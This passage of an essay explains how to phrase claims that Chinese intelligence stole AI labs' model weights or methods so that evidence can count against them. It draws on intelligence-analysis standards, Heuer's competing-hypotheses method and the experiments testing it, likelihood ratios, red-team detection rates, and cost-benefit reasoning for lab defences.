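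A year without a reported theft would be stronger evidence in Europe that none occurred, but mainly for the officials who receive the reports. If a lab notices half of all thefts of its weights and always reports them, an official who put the chance of a theft at one in two should lower it to one in three after a year without a report. The public doesn't see whether a report has arrived, so it learns nothing from the rule itself. The AI Office could change that by publishing a yearly count of reported weight thefts, even when the count is zero. It wouldn't have to name a company or describe an attack. A count of zero would still be weak evidence about the theft of algorithmic secrets, which companies are less likely to notice losing and mostly don't have to report.

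## How to state a claim of state theft so that evidence can count against it

The claim that every leading AI lab is "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" does not specify what the CCP has accessed, when, or what we would expect to see if the claim were wrong. The lab official who was reassured because no look-alike Chinese model had appeared was just as vague, since "nothing was stolen" could refer to the model weights or to an overheard remark.

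Both claims can be rewritten so that evidence bears on them. A testable claim names the actor, the asset and the period, and gives a probability. It also describes what people should see if it is true and if it is false. The person making it decides beforehand which results would lower the probability, and roughly by how much.

### Who, what, when and how likely

Tracing an attack to a country's computers may not show who was responsible. Herbert Lin's 2012 article *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* gives the example of an attack on the United States that investigators trace to computers in an imaginary country, Zendia. Zendia's leaders may have ordered the attack, or junior officials may have acted without telling them. Patriotic citizens may have done it while the government looked away, or a criminal gang may have done it at the government's request. Someone in another country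 may also have taken over the Zendian computers. The technical evidence may fit all five explanations.

"China stole it" can have the same range of meanings. The judge threw out Linwei Ding's espionage counts, so whether his theft confirms a claim about "China" depends on the claim's wording.

*Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* (Porter, 2016) suggests that when intruders may have planted false clues, investigators can narrow the list of suspects by asking how many people the operation needed, how well organised they had to be, and who would have paid for it. Porter thinks the scale of the effort is harder to disguise than the technical traces. Stealing from five labs for a year would point to a large organisation, while one employee with a notes app could have been working for himself. But these questions only help once somebody has discovered the operation.

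Anyone who claims state theft should say whether the thief took weights or methods, because a lab is much more likely to notice the theft of weights than of methods. They should also give start and end dates. Companies delete old logs, so a claim about last month is far easier to check than one about 2023.

American intelligence agencies have a standard scale for expressing probability in words. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the office that oversees those agencies (ODNI), defines "likely" as 55–80%, "very likely" as 80–95% and "almost certain" as 95–99%. Private writers don't have to follow this scale, and the Harris brothers may have meant something looser by "almost certainly". Giving the probability as a number would make clear how likely they think the claim is.

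The directive also tells analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence, and never to put the two in one sentence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. For example, anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

The distinction has caused trouble in practice. According to a paper released by the National Intelligence University (2024), based on information up to April 2019, the directive never defined its confidence levels and agencies applied different criteria. The current text still doesn't define them. The paper also gives an example of a combination that makes no sense, in which an analyst says that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but that he has low confidence in this judgement. Evidence that poor would not justify near certainty.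 Someone writing about AI theft can avoid the problem by giving a probability and then describing the evidence behind it in plain words.

ODNI also requires analysts to separate what they know from what they assume, to explain what follows if an assumption is wrong, and, where appropriate, to name developments that would change their judgement. People who make public claims about AI theft rarely name such developments.

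### Evidence that tells explanations apart

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) applies psychologists' experiments to how intelligence analysts judge incomplete and ambiguous information. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out an eight-step method for comparing explanations. Richards Heuer, who had worked at the CIA, had noticed that analysts tend to choose the explanation that seems right and then look for evidence that fits it. They usually find plenty, because most of that evidence fits the other explanations too.

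In Heuer's method, the analyst lists all the reasonable explanations, then all the important evidence, including expected evidence that is missing. The analyst puts these in a grid, with explanations across the top and evidence down the side. Working through one piece of evidence at a time, the analyst judges how well it fits each explanation and removes any that fits all of them equally well. The analyst then tries to disprove each explanation and checks whether the result depends on one or two items that could be wrong. The final report covers every explanation, not just the most likely one, and lists future events that would change the result.

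The key idea is diagnosticity, Heuer's term for how well a piece of evidence distinguishes between explanations. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Much of the evidence about AI theft has the same limitation. The lack of a look-alike Chinese model is consistent with the secret use of stolen weights, the theft of methods, and no theft at all. Poor security makes a theft more likely, so it belongs in the starting estimate, but a lab's security would be just as poor if nobody had yet exploited it.

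Heuer's main example supports people who doubt that a lack of evidence shows nothing is happening. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons after American intelligence had reported no sign that a test was coming soon. Heuer thought this confused an unproven explanation, which has no evidence for it, with a disproved one, which has evidence against it. Before writing "there is no evidence that", analysts should ask whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if the thing were true. In this case the answer might well have been no, because India had good reason to hide its preparations.

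But Heuer wrote that analysts should keep the possibility of deception open until they had disproved it, or at least until a systematic search had found nothing. He didn't say how good the search had to be, and measuring its detection probability fills that gap.

He also listed four reasons why expected evidence might be missing: the event hasn't happened, such events normally leave no visible evidence, somebody is concealing the evidence, or nobody has looked. Anyone claiming theft should say which of the last three applies, because each can be checked in a different way. For example, an investigator can search where nobody has looked, or look for backups of logs that the thief deleted.

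### Does Heuer's method work?

Experiments give little support to the full method. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two groups and trained one group to use the method. Both groups then judged which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew how common each tribe was and had twelve clues, such as his age, languages and clothing. The trained analysts were better at judging which clues were useful, but the untrained ones gave slightly more accurate probabilities.

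A much simpler method did reduce the average error, by 61%. The researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts.

Mandel and colleagues think part of the problem is that the method ranks explanations only by the evidence against them. It therefore ranks an explanation with almost nothing in its favour and one weak point against it above one with four strong points in its favour and one strong point against it.

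This flaw is serious in a dispute about hidden theft. If a spy service is secretly running stolen weights, outsiders should expect to see almost nothing, so almost nothing they see can count against that explanation. It would score well under Heuer's method because it predicts so little.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested the method with more realistic evidence, which included words such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. They asked 227 Canadian graduates whether suspects in graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. People who used the method were no more consistent than those who didn't, and they tended to treat clues that favoured neither explanation as if they favoured one. Karvetski and Mandel also describe a reanalysis of the 2018 experiment, which found that the trained analysts were less likely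 to take account of how common each tribe was.

In the newest trial, reported in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 people with a background in assessing witnesses a summary of a child abuse case and told each that the defence, the prosecution side or the court had hired them. Using the method made no significant difference to how credible participants found the testimony or to which evidence they emphasised. However, the comparison group also had to consider alternative explanations, as German courts require, so the trial mostly tested whether the method's grid adds anything to considering alternatives.

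Otzipka and Volbert also list some favourable results, including a study in which the method reduced bias among people who weren't analysts. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that the method has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might help. Mandel co-wrote that review and the 2018 and 2020 papers, so the three are not independent.

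It seems sensible to keep Heuer's question about what each explanation predicts but drop his scoring. As an alternative, he suggested filling each box in the grid with the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation were true. Dividing the probability of the same evidence under one explanation by its probability under another gives a likelihood ratio.

### What five observations would show

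The table below applies this to two claims about an imaginary lab: that somebody stole its weights last year, and that somebody stole its methods. Each number is a likelihood ratio comparing the claim with no theft of that asset, so a number below 1 counts against the claim. The figures are illustrative.

| Observation | Theft of weights | Theft of methods | Best excuse for the side it counts against |
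|---|---|---|---|
| A search finds nothing, and the same team had caught 80% of test thefts of weights and 10% of test thefts of methods | 0.2, fairly strong evidence of no theft | 0.9, hardly any evidence | Real spies are better than the testers |
| Nobody opens the decoy research files for a year | 0.9, hardly any evidence | 0.6, weak evidence of no theft | The thief knew exactly which files to take, or was an employee who knew about the decoys |
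| A Chinese company's model fails to match the lab's in a provenance test | 0.9, hardly any evidence | 1, no evidence | The thief runs the model in private, or altered it to defeat the test |
| A defector says he worked with the stolen weights | 10, fairly strong evidence of theft | 1, no evidence | He invented it to win asylum, or repeated a rumour |
| Prosecutors charge an employee with copying methods for Chinese intelligence | 1, no evidence | 20, strong evidence of theft | A charge is not a conviction, and he may have misunderstood what he was allowed to copy |

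A failed match looks like weak evidence against weight theft. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it divides the odds that the tested model is a copy by about eight. It lowers the odds of theft much less, because most thieves might never release a copy. If only one weight thief in ten would have used the stolen file for this model, the test's error rates imply that the chance of no match is about 0.90 after a theft and 0.99 without one, so a failed match multiplies the odds of theft by about 0.91. A lab that announces a failed match should therefore say that it has cleared one model, not that its weights weren't stolen.

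The ratio for the defector assumes that one would come forward in 1% of years if there had been a theft and in 0.1% if there hadn't. A year without a defector then has a ratio of about 0.99. So a defector's account would be fairly strong evidence of theft, but the lack of one is almost no evidence against it.

Defectors can also lie. An informant code-named Curveball said he had worked as a chemical engineer on Iraq's biological weapons programme, and his fabricated claims helped motivate the 2003 invasion. Heuer advised analysts to note how easily somebody could fake each piece of evidence. A defector could easily invent a story, but would find it very hard to fake a large piece of the weights file, because the lab could compare it with the original.

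Each part of a claim needs its own row, because an indictment supports some parts more strongly than others. The ratio of 20 applies to the claim that somebody took the methods. The ratio for the claim that Chinese intelligence directed the defendant might be only 3, since prosecutors have lost on that point before.

Combining the rows means multiplying their ratios. Suppose a person starts at 30% for a theft of weights and 70% for a theft of methods. After the clean search and the untouched decoys, these probabilities fall to about 7% and 56%, because the two results together are much stronger evidence against a theft of weights than against a theft of methods.

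However, multiplying is right only if the results are independent. A trusted employee might escape both the search and the decoys, so the second result would add less than it seems to. People are bad at noticing this. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which users of Heuer's method tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence.

### Rewriting the claim that every lab is penetrated

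The Harris brothers' sentence gives an actor and a rough probability. It needs a definition of "penetrated", a list of labs, a date and some expected observations. A testable version that keeps its full strength might read:

> On 1 April 2025, at least one person working for a Chinese intelligence agency had access to unpublished research at each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Probability: 95%.

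This example is invented, and the brothers may have meant something else, but evidence could count against it. If the claim is true, good searches of the five labs' records for that spring should find an intruder at most of the labs, and arrests or defectors' accounts should eventually point to several of them. If it is false, the searches should keep finding nothing, and people who vouched for the claim may turn out to have been guessing.

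To set the terms in advance, suppose that each search has a 60% chance of finding such a person and, as a simplification, that Chinese intelligence was in all five labs or in none. Someone who starts out 95% confident that it was in all five should then lower their confidence as follows.

| Labs searched, with nothing found | Probability that all five were penetrated |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 88% |
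| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 16% |

Someone who believes the theft happened might object that a spy service good enough to escape one search would probably escape the others too. The objection is reasonable and would make the probability of theft fall more slowly with each search that finds nothing, but the believer has to raise it before the searches and put a number on it.

Outsiders can't order these searches, so the claim may stay untested for years. But the brothers could make one important check without access to a lab's computers. They could ask the former defence official they rely on whether he saw evidence of intrusions or inferred them from the labs' poor security, and publish his answer without naming him. If he only inferred them, the claim's probability should fall a long way.

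Until then, the published evidence supports low confidence at best, which is too little to justify "almost certainly". It better supports the weaker claim that Chinese intelligence *likely* (55–80%) obtained unpublished methods from at least one of the five labs by April 2025. A search that found no breach at one lab could not refute this claim, but readers don't have to trust evidence they haven't seen to accept it.

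### Rewriting the claim that nothing was stolen

The lab official's reasoning has different gaps. He gave no probability, and he didn't say what he meant by "nothing", how similar a Chinese model would have to be, how long he would wait for one, or why a thief would release it.

His observation does support a narrower claim. For an imaginary model released in March 2026, it might be:

> There is a 95% probability that no Chinese company offered customers a copy of our model, or a lightly altered one, between 1 March and 1 December 2026.

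That figure should fall if a Chinese model equals the original within weeks, especially at hacking. It should fall much more if a provenance test shows a match, or if a rival's model gives the lab's planted reply to a secret phrase.

If the official wants to say that nobody took the weights at all, he needs evidence from inside the lab. Suppose he thinks there was a 20% chance of a theft in those nine months. A red team has tried to copy the weights 20 times, and his staff noticed 16 of the attempts. They have also reviewed complete traffic records for the period and found nothing. With a detection probability of 80%, the chance of a theft falls from 20% to about 5%, so he could write:

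> We estimate a 95% probability that nobody copied the model's weights out of our servers between 1 March and 1 December 2026. This estimate relies on complete traffic records and on the assumption that real thieves are no harder to notice than our testers.

With only twenty tests, the 95% confidence interval for the detection probability runs from about 56% to 94%, which would put the chance of a theft between about 1% and 10%.

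The official can also say what would change his mind. If an auditor found that three months of the traffic records were missing, the detection probability would drop from 80% to about 53%, assuming that a theft was equally likely in any month and that nobody could have noticed one during the gap. The chance of a theft would then rise from 5% to about 10%. It should rise further if the gap looked deliberate, if a better red team got the weights out unnoticed, or if the FBI warned of a possible theft.

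None of this covers the lab's training methods. The official probably doesn't know whether somebody has taken those, because his staff would be unlikely to notice.

### Planning for a theft that may not have happened

Companies don't have to believe in a theft before defending against one. This answers a security chief who might object that testing claims of theft helps the thief. On this view, the better a spy hides, the more often a claim about him will fail its tests, and a company that waits for proof will lose everything first.

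Suppose a theft of weights would cost a lab $5 billion, and a new defence costs $50 million and would halve the chance of a theft next year. The defence is worth buying if that chance is above 2%, because half of 2% of $5 billion is $50 million. If a theft would cost $50 billion, the defence is worth buying if the chance is above 0.2%. A bigger loss justifies acting at a lower probability, but it doesn't make the theft more likely, so a lab that buys the defence on an estimate of 3% should still give 3% as the chance of a theft without it.

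This is easy to forget when information is scarce. Lin explains that analysts often feel obliged to present the worst case, and that policymakers tend to have no use for highly uncertain assessments. Analysts who know what an adversary *could* do, but not how skilled it is in practice, have to assume that it makes no mistakes. They know their own side better and assume that it will perform as usual. They therefore compare a perfect attacker with an average defender and conclude that the attacker would win, even if the two are evenly matched.

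People who argue that weak defences mean total theft describe the labs' real failings in detail, but then imagine a Chinese service that takes every opportunity and never makes a mistake. Actual spies miss things, fight over budgets and get caught. Lin quotes a former Justice Department official who called colleagues "often wrong, but never in doubt" after seeing them confidently name who was behind an attack and turn out to be wrong on every point.

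Lin advised readers of threat assessments to allow for these pressures. He still thought the threat was serious, accepted that an adversary's real intentions might be as bad as the worst case, and wrote that policymakers had to act despite the uncertainty.

He divided the possible responses into keeping the adversary out and learning to manage without what the adversary might take away. He was mainly thinking of computer systems that an attack might disable, but the division also applies to AI companies. A lab can improve the security of its weights. It can also plan as if a rival already had them, for instance by not relying on the model's secrecy to prevent misuse and by replacing any passwords an intruder might have read. Neither measure requires the lab to announce a breach.

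The estimate still matters for deciding how to divide the budget. Lin argued that someone who thinks the worst case is likely should spend relatively more on coping with the loss. New security measures may be the best purchase available if China doesn't have the current model, but will protect only the next one if it does. So a planner who assumes the worst for every purpose will tend to underfund the defences that could still work.

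Some decisions need belief, or something close to it. Sanctions, retaliation and a public accusation against a named company are hard to justify on a 3% chance, and so is barring researchers from their work because of where they were born. The probability needed for action should be higher when a mistake would harm innocent people.

The security chief's stronger objection is that publishing a lab's tests would tell the thief what to avoid, and a decoy is useless once the thief knows where it is. But a test can be fixed in advance without being published. A lab, or a critic with confidential sources, could write down the claim, the searches and the results that would change the claim's probability, and leave the document with an independent auditor. The auditor could later check whether the lab or critic had kept to it.
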